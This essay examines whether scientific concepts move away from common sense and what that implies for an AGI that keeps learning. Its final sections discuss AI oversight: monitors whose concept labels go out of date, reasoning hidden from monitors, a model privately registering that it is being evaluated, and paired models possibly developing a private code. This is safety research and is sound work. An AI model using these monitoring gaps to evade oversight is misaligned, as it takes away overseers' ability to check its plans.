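The two accounts also differ on who should become less productive. People choose their training early in life, so a growing burden should make each generation less productive than the last at the same age. A shortage of ideas should affect everyone working at the time, including those who trained decades ago. Economists could test this by following people who stay in one field and comparing their output with the usual pattern for their age. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. After the Soviet release, established mathematicians narrowed their work much less than newcomers did, as a burden would imply. But in drugs and biotechnology, inventors waited longer between patents, which looks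 more like a shortage of ideas.

Both accounts predict a burst of discoveries when a new field opens. Paul Dirac later recalled the early years of quantum mechanics as a time when second-rate physicists could easily do first-rate work, which is consistent with a fresh supply of easy problems. But easy problems should have helped physicists of every age, and the share of prize-winning work done by young physicists rose. An explanation without the burden of knowledge would need another reason why older physicists benefited less.

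## Whether scientific concepts move away from common sense

A discovery can shorten a student's training but make the ideas they learn harder to reconcile with everyday experience. Studies of careers, teams and citations mostly concern how much there is to know. They don't show whether scientists also come to think with different concepts from everyone else.

The psychologist Andrew Shtulman (2014) illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. Neptune was one more planet, so anyone who knew what a planet was could understand its discovery. Heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, forced people to change their idea of a planet to include the Earth. If science grew only by discoveries like Neptune, the public would know a shrinking share of it but could still understand any part they looked up.

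### The everyday picture and the scientific picture

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, an essay from the early 1960s, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars contrasted two pictures of human beings and their world. The manifest image contains people and the things they can perceive. The scientific image explains what people perceive by postulating things they cannot perceive, such as particles and fields.

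In Sellars's account, people can refine the manifest image through careful observation and statistics. They can discover within it that litmus paper turns red in acid, and they leave it only when they explain the color by how chemical compounds absorb and emit radiation. By this test, much modern research stays close to common sense. A trial may need advanced statistics to show that patients on a new drug live longer, but its result is about familiar things such as people, pills and deaths.

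Sellars doubted that the scientific image could simply absorb the manifest one. Pieces of wood can make up a ladder although none of them is a ladder, because being a ladder depends only on how the pieces are shaped and arranged. He thought a pink ice cube was a harder case. It looks pink all the way through, however finely one divides it, and no arrangement of colorless particles seems to produce that. He wanted philosophers to combine both images in one view, as a person sees one scene with two eyes.

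Sellars describes a difference in kind, and it need not grow. The Greek atomists already explained visible things by invisible particles, so science departed from common sense in this way long ago. Sellars's account does not imply that later theories are further from common sense than earlier ones.

Sellars's contrast also assumes that the everyday picture is stable enough for comparison. *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image*, a reply to Sellars, suggests that such formulations may be "full of false contrasts". Everyday ideas change, and people who never studied biology now talk about germs and genes. A gap measured from what the public currently believes would therefore have a starting point that shifts over time.

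Untaught ideas probably change much less than scientific concepts do. McCauley (2015), in *Maturationally Natural Cognition, Radically Counter-Intuitive Science, and the Theory-Ladenness of Perception*, argues that some fast, automatic ways of perceiving and thinking emerge during normal development, and that culture tunes them but does not produce them. If so, children born in 1700 and in 2000 developed much the same untaught ideas.

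### Kuhn on specialties that cannot translate each other

Late in his career, Thomas Kuhn became interested in the distance between specialties. *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) starts from the rule that two words for kinds of things can't apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. Every dog is an animal, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. If naturalists found a creature that seemed to be both, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word for it.

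Kuhn held that a single vocabulary cannot contain two overlapping kinds unless one includes all of the other. This rule prevents translation between the Ptolemaic and Copernican meanings of "planet." Ptolemy counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun or Moon. Both counted Mars, so the two kinds overlap, but neither includes all of the other. An astronomer can learn both meanings but has to remember which one is in use. Kuhn described such people as bilinguals, not translators.

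Kuhn thought that specialties also drift apart from one another. After a scientific revolution there are usually more specialties than before, each with some vocabulary of its own. Physical chemistry and molecular biology, which scientists welcomed as reunions of older fields, became separate fields with their own journals and societies. Kuhn compared this process to the formation of species. A population has to stop interbreeding with others before it can become a new species, and he suspected that specialists likewise need some isolation to develop powerful tools. He came to this view "with much reluctance" and thought that progress probably required narrower expertise.

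Kuhn argued from first principles and a few historical cases, without quantitative data. Later evidence supports part of his argument, since familiar words such as "power" and "bias" have different meanings in different subfields. Philosophers still disagree about the rest. McDowell (2025) distinguishes the failure of translation between old and new theories from the emergence of new specialties. Politi uses the discovery of the structure of DNA to argue that specialties differ in their methods as well as their meanings. If so, learning a neighboring field's vocabulary would not be enough to follow its work.

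Two vocabularies can also clash when both are close to common sense. A botanist calls a tomato a fruit and a cook calls it a vegetable, but each can understand the other's reasons in a minute. Kuhn's argument therefore concerns the gap between specialists and doesn't establish how far any of them is from the public.

### How one concept becomes two

Psychologists have studied how lay people understand science by watching them learn it. Susan Carey, who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, describes concepts as mental units about the size of a word, such as heat, weight or alive. Her article *Cognitive science and science education* discusses the paradox that students have to interpret a lesson using the ideas they already have, which are the ones the teacher wants to replace.

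In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) summarize two accounts of how concepts change when a student succeeds in learning science. In Carey's account, students split one concept into two or merge two into one. In the account of another psychologist, Michelene Chi, they move a concept from one basic category to another, for example from substances to processes. The concept of heat changes in both ways.

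Before they study physics, people tend to think of heat as an invisible substance that flows into a pan, escapes through an open door and stays trapped under a coat. They also tend not to distinguish how hot a thing is from how much heat it holds. *Temperature is measuring the heat of something …*, the title of Taber's interview with a pupil named Bill, combines the two ideas. Bill was in his first year of secondary school and could already describe how heat gives particles the energy to spread out.

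When two cups of water, each at 50 °C, are poured together, the combined water holds twice as much heat as either cup did, but a thermometer still reads 50 °C. Only heat adds up, so heat and temperature can't be the same quantity.

Melting ice separates them more sharply. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram of water at 0 °C, the mixture settles at 40 °C. But if the cold kilogram is ice, all of it melts and the mixture ends at about 0 °C. The hot water has given up

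heat = mass × specific heat × fall in temperature = 1 × 4.18 × 80 = 334 kilojoules

and nothing has become warmer. To anyone with a single concept, heating something without making it hotter is a contradiction. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black resolved it around 1760 by treating heat and temperature as two quantities. The ice had taken in heat, which melted it without raising its temperature. *Learning: Conceptual Change* gives this as a standard example of differentiation, the splitting of one concept into two, along with the distinction children learn to draw between weight and density.

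Black's distinction still allows heat to be a substance, as many of his contemporaries thought it was. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that workmen boring cannon in Munich could go on producing heat for as long as their horses kept turning the machine. A substance stored in the metal should have run out. Chi's kind of change came when physicists eventually stopped classing heat as a substance and defined it as energy moving from a hotter object to a colder one. A student who makes this change has to give up several familiar inferences together, including that heat must be stored somewhere and that a coat produces heat, when it only slows the loss.

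When students learn Newton's physics, they merge two concepts, rest and steady motion in a straight line. Newton's physics treats these as the same condition because neither needs a force to continue. Students who haven't been taught this see them as different. They think a moving object carries an internal push, or impetus, and stops when the push runs out.

Understanding natural selection, like understanding heat, requires a change of category. Shtulman and Lombrozo's *Bundles of Contradiction* gives three explanations of the giraffe's long neck: a creator gave it to the giraffe, giraffes got it by stretching day after day, or giraffes that happened to be born with longer necks survived better and had more offspring. In the third explanation, long necks become more common in the population without any individual giraffe's neck changing, so a student who looks for an animal that adapted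 will not find one.

### Old ideas survive training

Psychologists long assumed that a scientific theory replaces the intuitive one. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares this supposed replacement to remodeling a house, which erases the old layout. Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested the assumption in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012) by asking 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten subjects, with four statements per concept.

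One set of statements, for example, was about sources of heat. "Ovens produce heat" is both intuitively and scientifically true, and "rain produces heat" is false in both senses. "Coats produce heat" is intuitively true but scientifically false, and "pressure produces heat" is intuitively false but scientifically true. If training had erased the intuitive theory, students should have handled all four statements equally well.

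Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports that when science and intuition disagreed, students took almost half a second longer to answer, on average, and made more mistakes. This pattern appeared for 43 of the 50 concepts, even though the students had taken about three college courses in mathematics and science. According to Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction*, individual students got between 59 and 89 percent of the answers right.

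A smaller version with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel had published the year before, gives results by subject.

| Subject | Correct when science and intuition agree | Correct when they disagree | Extra time when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 85% | 61% | 0.56 seconds |
| Motion | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds (not statistically significant) |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |

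On questions about motion and evolution where science and intuition disagreed, these students did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had probably never learned the scientific concept. These results are better evidence that conceptual change often fails than that old and new ideas coexist. The result for heat is more convincing evidence of coexistence, because most answers were right but still slow.

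Some of the statements are also disputable. The researchers counted "ice has heat" as scientifically true, but a physicist who reserves the word "heat" for energy in transit could fairly call it false. They counted "sound travels through foam" as false, although foam only muffles sound. The first classification would exaggerate the conflict and the second would hide some of it, so they don't obviously bias the result in one direction.

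A more serious possibility is that people are slow because they have learned the counterintuitive facts less well. But according to Scientific American's article, the students with the best scores were especially slow on the conflicting statements. People may also be slow because some examples are less typical. They take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, and nobody concludes from this that they once had a theory that penguins were not birds. Air may likewise be an atypical example of matter.

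Neither explanation easily accounts for evidence from patients with Alzheimer's disease. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, describe studies in which these patients, with no time limit, tended to judge that the Sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. Young children make the same mistakes, but healthy people of the patients' age did not. The patients performed normally on physical reasoning tasks that made similar demands, so general confusion doesn't explain their answers. They seem never to have lost the childhood idea that living things are things that move by themselves.

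### Professional scientists

If long practice removed the old ideas, scientists should no longer have them. Shtulman and Harrington gave the same 200 statements to 104 students and to 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The students were 0.36 seconds slower on conflicting statements, and the older adults were 0.69 seconds slower.

Older people were slower at everything, and fractions had an unusually large effect on the averages. Without fractions, the delays were about 0.31 seconds for younger people and 0.54 seconds for older people, or 9 and 12 percent of the time each group took on the other statements. The conflict evidently persists through decades of adult life, but the evidence that it grows with age is much weaker.

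The older group included ten science professors. They were more accurate than the other participants, and their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. Shtulman and Harrington treat the three delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real reduction of a third or more. The smaller delay is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the best students were the slowest.

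Other studies looked at scientists closer to their own subjects. Biology professors at Yale took longer to judge that plants are alive than that animals are, and they made more mistakes about plants. Physicists answering under time pressure accepted explanations that give nature a purpose, such as that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that these studies share a weakness, because a biologist who works on reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does, and a string theorist may seldom think about moss.

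Shtulman and Young therefore tried to change the conflict directly. They gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, and the students judged statements about both subjects before and after it. In the subject they had studied, their accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81 to 92 percent, and the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The students also became faster, but by about as much in the subject they had not studied, so the gain in speed came from practice with the task. In an experiment with 100 other students, the 34 who saw scientific images, such as diagrams, between statements were more accurate than those who saw everyday photographs or no images, but they were no faster.

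Training thus seems to add new concepts without deleting the old ones. Scientists are bilingual in roughly Kuhn's sense. A physicist can calculate the flow of energy through a wall and then ask someone to close the door to keep the heat in. The everyday idea also remains useful. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* mentions the common but mistaken belief that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. This belief extends the rule that moving closer to a heat source makes you warmer, which is true at a campfire.

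The gap between scientists and the public is lopsided because scientists still have the intuitive ideas that laypeople use. They can understand a lay explanation and see where it goes wrong, while laypeople can't understand the scientific idea until someone teaches it to them. Because every child starts with the intuitive theory, each generation has to work through the change in concepts as well as memorize the facts.

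### Whether the public has learned more

The gap also depends on what laypeople know, and long-running surveys show no sign of a decline. The National Science Foundation has asked American adults many of the same short questions since the 1980s. The share who say that the Earth goes around the Sun has stayed near three-quarters. The share who know that antibiotics don't kill viruses rose from about a quarter in 1988 to about half in 2001, then leveled off.

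The political scientist Jon Miller used a stricter test, meant to identify people who could follow the science pages of a serious newspaper. By his estimate, the share of American adults who passed rose from about 10 percent in 1988 to 28 percent in 2008. He attributed much of the increase to American colleges, which require even students in other subjects to take science courses.

Survey results in Europe are similar. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, about two-thirds of people knew that the Earth goes around the Sun in both 2001 and 2005. The share who answered the question about antibiotics correctly rose from about 40 to 46 percent, but the two surveys covered different populations because ten countries joined the Union between them.

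Such questions measure agreement as well as knowledge. In 2012 only 48 percent of Americans said it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the interviewer began the statement with "according to the theory of evolution", 72 percent said it was true. Many people evidently knew what the theory implies but did not believe it. Shtulman and Harrington cite other research in which people's knowledge of science was often unrelated to whether they accepted its conclusions on evolution or climate change.

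The questions also concern old science, such as the ideas Copernicus published in 1543 and Darwin published in *Origin of Species* in 1859. Better answers show that more people have taken the first steps away from common sense, but not how far those people still are from current research.

### What a measure of conceptual distance would need

To calculate conceptual distance, the number of steps from common sense to an idea, someone would have to list the concepts that each idea requires, then apply a rule:

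d(c) = 0 if concept c belongs to common sense

d(c) = 1 + the largest d among the concepts that c requires, otherwise

The concept of heat illustrates both the rule and a problem with it. Suppose a teacher starts with invisible moving particles, which are one step from common sense. Thermal energy, the total energy of the particles, is two steps away. Temperature, which depends on the particles' average energy of motion, is three steps away. Heat, the energy that passes between objects because their temperatures differ, is four.

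Another teacher might start with a thermometer. The first step defines temperature as whatever the thermometer reads. The second defines heat as whatever passes from the object with the higher reading to the one with the lower until the readings agree. This is close to Black's own route, and it separates heat from temperature without mentioning particles. A concept's distance from common sense therefore depends partly on how people teach it. A sensible measure would count the steps in the shortest route that still lets the student use the concept for its purpose, and better teaching could then reduce the distance without any change in the science.

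Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as one new concept. *What changes in conceptual change* (diSessa and Sherin, 1998) argues that many answers to the question in its title assume what they should explain, and that the others need to be more precise. Some psychologists think untaught people have loose collections of beliefs rather than theories. If so, it would be harder to count the concepts a student has to replace.

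The delays in the true-or-false experiments can't be used to measure how far a concept is from common sense, because an idea can conflict strongly with intuition and still be only a few steps away. Among the students that Shtulman and Harrington tested, fractions caused the longest delay, at 0.84 seconds, compared with 0.36 for genetics and 0.10 for motion. Yet schools teach fractions to young children, and few people would place them further from common sense than genetics. The rule that 1/30 is smaller than 1/13 is a short step, but it contradicts what children know about whole numbers.

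To show that science as a whole is moving away from common sense, one needs the average distance of its concepts, or the distance of the ideas that working scientists use most. The distance of the most remote concept can't fall unless scientists discard concepts or find shorter routes to them, and it can rise even when nearly all new work stays close to common sense. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas at distance 3, and in one decade scientists add 999 more at distance 3 and one at distance 10. The maximum more than triples, while the average rises from 3 to about 3.004.

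No one seems to have measured how the distance between scientific concepts and common sense has changed over time. The difficulty of scientific prose can't substitute for this measure, because long words can express simple ideas. A researcher could sample papers from each decade, ask specialists which concepts a reader needs, and trace those concepts back through the textbooks of the time. The specialists would have to judge the papers without knowing their dates, since they might otherwise assume that recent ideas are deeper.

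The limited evidence doesn't suggest that scientific concepts move steadily away from common sense. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, diSessa lists topics that students find extremely difficult and that conventional teaching usually fails to get across. They include density, Newtonian mechanics and evolution, all of which are more than 150 years old. If the distance from common sense had grown steadily, one might expect these older topics to be comparatively easy. Much of the distance seems to date from the founding of each science. Some fields have surely built longer chains of concepts that depend on one another since then, but how typical those fields are is unknown.

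### Teaching a chain link by link

Even if the chains are growing, an ordinary student may still be able to learn an idea at the end of a long one, because students can take the steps one at a time. Kuhn thought that vocabularies always overlap in large part, since otherwise nobody could use one to learn another. A student who has learned to distinguish heat from temperature can use both concepts in the next lesson. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, calls conceptual change extremely difficult but writes that all normally developing children are capable of it, and that researchers and teachers are making very good progress in learning how to produce it.

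When each concept depends on the ones before it, moving on before students have understood each one does more harm the longer the sequence is. Suppose a student has a 95 percent chance of grasping each new concept in one lesson if they have understood the earlier ones. If the class moves on regardless, the student's chance of learning all the concepts in a sequence of 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and for 40 concepts it is 13 percent. If the teacher instead repeats each lesson until the student understands it, with the same chance each time, 20 concepts take about 21 lessons on average and 40 take about 42.

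Real links differ in difficulty, and students forget, so a long chain probably loses more students than this. The old intuitions also remain, and students may have to suppress them at every step. But the arithmetic shows that few students may reach the end of a chain even when each link is within most people's ability. For a student with enough time and help, a longer chain mainly means more to learn, which adds to the burden of knowledge without making the ideas impossible to understand.

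## What the trend implies for an artificial general intelligence that keeps learning

If each new concept builds on the last and takes six months to master, and nobody can study for more than 25 years, then no one can get more than 50 concepts beyond common sense, however many generations of scientists came before. Specialization does not raise this limit. A biologist can leave physics to a colleague, but someone who wants to understand the 60th concept can't leave the first 30 to somebody else, because the later ones depend on them.

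An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might have no such limit. The argument that its concepts would end up far from ours runs as follows:

- Learning moves concepts away from common sense.
- In humans this can only go so far, because people die, learn slowly and have to teach every newcomer from the beginning.
- An AGI could run indefinitely, learn quickly and pass on its knowledge by copying.
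- Its concepts could therefore keep moving until people could no longer follow them.

The need to teach is probably the most important human limit. If no student can learn a physicist's idea, it is lost when the physicist dies. The ideas that survive in human science are therefore those that a student can reach from common sense, whereas a system that copies itself doesn't need its ideas to be teachable.

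Most of the evidence for a growing burden of knowledge has little bearing on this argument. The ages of Nobel laureates, the size of teams and the number of fields a mathematician works in describe careers, which depend on lifespans, grants, hiring and customs of authorship. These measures suggest how people and institutions respond when there is more to learn, but they don't show what happens to the concepts of a single mind that keeps learning for centuries.

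The claim that learning moves concepts away from common sense rests on individual cases, not a measured trend. Much learning also leaves concepts unchanged. An AGI could catalogue proteins for the equivalent of a thousand years and still mean by "protein" what a biochemist means today.

### Learning once and copying the result

In Jones's model of inventors, the cost of education is (bD)^ε, where b is breadth of expertise, D is the depth of knowledge and ε sets how steeply the cost rises. A system that learned everything would have a breadth of 1, so its education would cost D^ε. If its owners then made N copies, each would cost

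cost per copy = D^ε ÷ N

Suppose ε is 1 and reaching every frontier in science takes 10,000 years of study. A person who studies for 20 years covers one five-hundredth of science, so an idea that requires knowledge of 1 percent of science takes five such people. If a system does the equivalent of 10,000 years of study and its owners make a million copies, the study averages a hundredth of a year per copy, or less than four days. Every copy covers all of science and needs no colleague to supply missing knowledge.

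Now suppose depth doubles. A person who still studies for 20 years covers half as much as before, and the same idea takes ten people. The time each copy needs to learn rises to about a week. These numbers are invented and are not a forecast, but they show that specialization and large teams could disappear while human understanding fell further behind. Each copy would have known 500 times as much as a trained person before the doubling and 1,000 times as much after it. Yet an economist who checked the copies for later first contributions, narrower careers and larger teams would find no sign of a growing burden.

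The result depends on making enough copies. If ε were 2, doubling the depth would quadruple the cost of learning everything, and the owners would need four times as many copies to keep the cost per copy the same.

Copying also passes on only what the system knew when it was copied. If one copy then works in a chemistry laboratory and another in a hospital, they will become specialists unless their developers can merge what each has learned. They might also work in teams simply to finish sooner, but new knowledge would still take time to gather. An AGI, like a doctor, has to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year clinical trial.

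### A world model without labels

The argument applies most directly to a system that learns as people do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a hypothetical system of this kind, brain-like AGI, which would use principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and cerebellum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function to replace those drives. Byrnes considers it an unsolved problem how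 to write one that makes the system care whether people live or die.

A world model is the learned internal account of how things work that a mind or AI system uses to predict and plan. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns its world model from scratch, and a brain-like AGI would do the same. The concepts in its world model would have no labels, unlike those in a hand-built database, where programmers name each concept as they enter it. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system predicts better, and nobody decides what any of the numbers stand for. Some pattern of activity might come to represent snow, but a researcher would have to discover this by watching when the pattern appears and what happens when they suppress it. This is much easier if the researcher already has the concept of snow.

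Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think that evolution built some concepts into the cortex, so it doesn't learn from scratch. The dispute affects how close an AGI's first ideas would be to ours. If some of common sense is innate, a system without those concepts might begin further from us than a child does. If children learn it all from experiences like handling cups and watching faces, a system with similar experience might begin with similar ideas, and any distance would come from what it learned later.

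Byrnes distinguishes brain-like AGI from today's large language models, which he says get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human writing. On this account, these models start with human vocabulary, which should keep their concepts closer to ours. He also wrote that they can't really figure things out beyond the range of human examples, the way societies of people can. That now looks too strong, since AI models have solved famous mathematics problems that people had not solved. But his main concern is systems that keep changing their world models as they run.

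He warns against relying on interpretability, the study of what an AI system's internal states represent, to make such a system safe. Some of what the system learned might be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Labeling ten million entries in the world model, at one minute each, would also take a person about 80 years of full-time work. Other AI systems could label them much faster, but the world model would keep changing. A company that paused its AGI to recheck the labels might also lose business to one that didn't.

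### Labels and goals that go out of date

Suppose researchers find the pattern for heat in a young AGI that has not yet learned to distinguish heat from temperature. They label it and build a monitor that warns them whenever one of the system's plans would heat a chemical store. Later the system splits the concept in two, as Joseph Black did, and the labeled pattern comes to represent only temperature. The monitor then misses a plan that feeds energy into a melting solid, whose temperature does not rise until it has melted, even though the system has hidden nothing and the monitor works as designed.

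A goal can go out of date in the same way. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it may no longer be obvious how good a given state of the world is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

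He proposes translating the goal by matching the new model to the old one, and tries this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

For each new square s, a program estimates the probability φ(r|s) that it corresponds to each old square r. The program adjusts these probabilities, along with a second set that runs from old squares to new ones, until each model predicts as well as possible what the other says the agent will do and see. The value of a new square is then

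new value of s = sum of φ(r|s) × old value of r, over all old squares

The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It divided the new middle square almost evenly between the old corridor's two middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square is worth 0, so the goal is unchanged.

The goal of standing on the second square from the left would have fared worse. The same probabilities would make the new second square worth 1 and the middle square worth about 0.5. Whether the middle square should be worth anything depends on why the programmers chose the second square, and neither model contains that information.

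De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. Another option is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal is a signal might manipulate the signal instead.

He also expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other, which gives some reason for optimism. He seems to be right about temperature. Quantum physics defines temperature differently from classical physics, but the two definitions agree closely for a room full of air, so a thermostat works whichever theory is true. A successful new theory generally has to reproduce what the old one got right.

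Concepts that people use to decide how to treat one another may not carry over so easily. Doctors long recognized death by the loss of heartbeat and breathing. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, these signs were no longer enough. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new criterion based on the brain. Its members could not have chosen a criterion from physiology alone, because they also had to consider what the concept of death was for, including deciding when doctors may end treatment or remove organs. An AGI with the goal of preventing deaths would also have to decide what counts as death, and it might face many other questions that no committee had considered.

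In *Sharp left turn discourse*, a January 2025 essay, Byrnes describes a disagreement about whether an AI's motivations would survive such changes. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can apply it in many kinds of situations. Pessimists ask whether that motivation would withstand learning that repeatedly changes the AI's ontology, ideas and options. Byrnes thought that no AI had yet gone through such a change, so the good behavior of existing systems could not settle the disagreement.

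### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

If the world favors certain concepts, an AGI may form concepts that people can recognize. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. He considers a concept natural when the same information shows up in many places. For example, light levels across a town rise and fall together, so any mind trying to predict them has a reason to form a concept like daytime. Wentworth expects AI systems to have concepts that people lack but could learn, as someone who grew up in a desert could learn about snow.

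*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that a world model may store its contents in a consistent format, in which case researchers who worked out the format could interpret the entire model at once.

Some evidence suggests that AI models converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that better language models arranged captions more like image models arranged the matching pictures. But the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot or a little. Treny Ortega's comparison of ten maps of science gave a similarly mixed result.

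These models learned mostly from text and pictures made by people, so they may agree because their training data came from the same source. A stronger test would compare a model trained on human writing with one trained only on raw measurements, such as readings from weather stations. If both formed a concept like a storm front, the way the world is would explain their agreement better than a shared vocabulary would.

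Even if the hypothesis is true, the gap could widen. Someone from a desert needs one new concept to understand snow, but an AGI's concept might depend on 60 others. Each could be natural and within human ability, yet learning all of them could take longer than a human life. Capable learners could also converge on concepts that depart from common sense. For example, a system that learned the world's regularities would need the intuitive idea of impetus only to predict what people believe.

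Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, is less optimistic than Wentworth about whether such concepts would overlap with ours. It compares a superintelligent AI to an alien species that lands on Earth with all its knowledge. Learning what the aliens know might take generations, and some of it might not overlap with human knowledge for cultural and philosophical reasons. This thought experiment assumes that the aliens' knowledge developed separately from ours, which isn't true of AI systems trained on human writing, at least at the start.

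An AGI might also keep its old concepts while acquiring new ones, as scientists seem to do. It could then explain its plans in everyday terms, and researchers could keep using many of their old labels.

Evidence from humans is a poor guide to whether an AGI that keeps learning would retain human concepts. Neural networks that train on new material often lose what they learned before unless their developers mix in some of the old material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An AGI's grasp of human concepts would then depend on whether it kept using them. An AGI that spoke with people every day would have a reason to keep them, while one that worked alone on physics for a century might not.

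Even if an AGI kept the old concepts as it learned, researchers overseeing it would also need to know which concepts it uses to make decisions. A physicist who designs insulation calculates with the scientific concept of heat, even when explaining the work to a customer in everyday words. An AGI could likewise plan with its newer concepts, and researchers who monitored only its everyday ones could read an accurate but simplified version of the plan and miss the part that mattered.

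### Whether AI can invent new scientific language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins rejects the idea that AI could take science beyond human concepts on its own. He distinguishes working in a closed domain, where people have already agreed on the entities and the data, from deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. According to Collins, the program found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from noise.

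Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, including some that people lack the speed or endurance to make. He counts chess, mathematics and protein structure prediction among these domains. His essay appeared a few days after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Collins's doubt about the rest of science comes from his view that intelligence is located in groups. Nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and no individual controls how the language develops. Scientific specialties have their own languages, which people learn by immersion in the group. Scientists invent new terms together when they meet unforeseen problems, and Collins thinks an AI that does not take part in such a community can't do this.

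If Collins is right, an AI's concepts can't move far from those of the scientists it learns from. But his argument doesn't rule out a community of AI systems developing its own concepts. Byrnes agrees with Collins about current models and writes that billions of them, left alone for thousands of years, would not develop science or invent a language unless their training data already contained one. He expects brain-like AGIs to be different because billions of people created language and science from nothing, so billions of systems that learn the same way should be able to do so too. Byrnes adds that a group of AGIs that exchange ideas in a language is itself an AGI.

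Simple experiments support part of Byrnes's reply. When researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on games the networks could win only by signaling to each other, the networks developed codes that worked. These codes usually refer to things like shapes and colors, so they are nothing like the vocabulary of a science, and they often don't much resemble human language either. An AI community might therefore meet Collins's condition for inventing new terms and still be hard for people to understand.

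A system can also use a concept without having a word for it. A program may predict how proteins fold using a regularity that neither it nor any biologist has described. Collins's argument is stronger for discoveries that scientists have to discuss and accept than for the internal concepts of a system that only has to produce results.

Like humans, AGIs that worked together would need to teach one another once copies had learned different things, and ideas that none of the others could learn might be lost. That would keep their concepts learnable by other AGIs, but it would not ensure that humans could learn them, because the lessons would start from what AGIs know instead of what children know.

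### What researchers can read inside models today

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

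Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well.

One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make strange concepts harder to notice, because researchers have less text to read. They do not show that the models' concepts have become stranger, since a person who does a sum in their head uses the same concepts as one who does it on paper.

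The natural language autoencoder is one tool for turning a language model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of the model. The first copy describes one of the original model's internal states in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal states represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

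This method might offer a rough way to detect concepts that have no human name. If a state depends on such a concept, a short description in ordinary language should leave something out and make the reconstruction worse. Developers could check whether the reconstruction error grows as a system learns. But a large error might only mean that the first copy describes states badly. A small error would not prove that the words have their usual meanings, because training does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, and the two copies could develop a private code.

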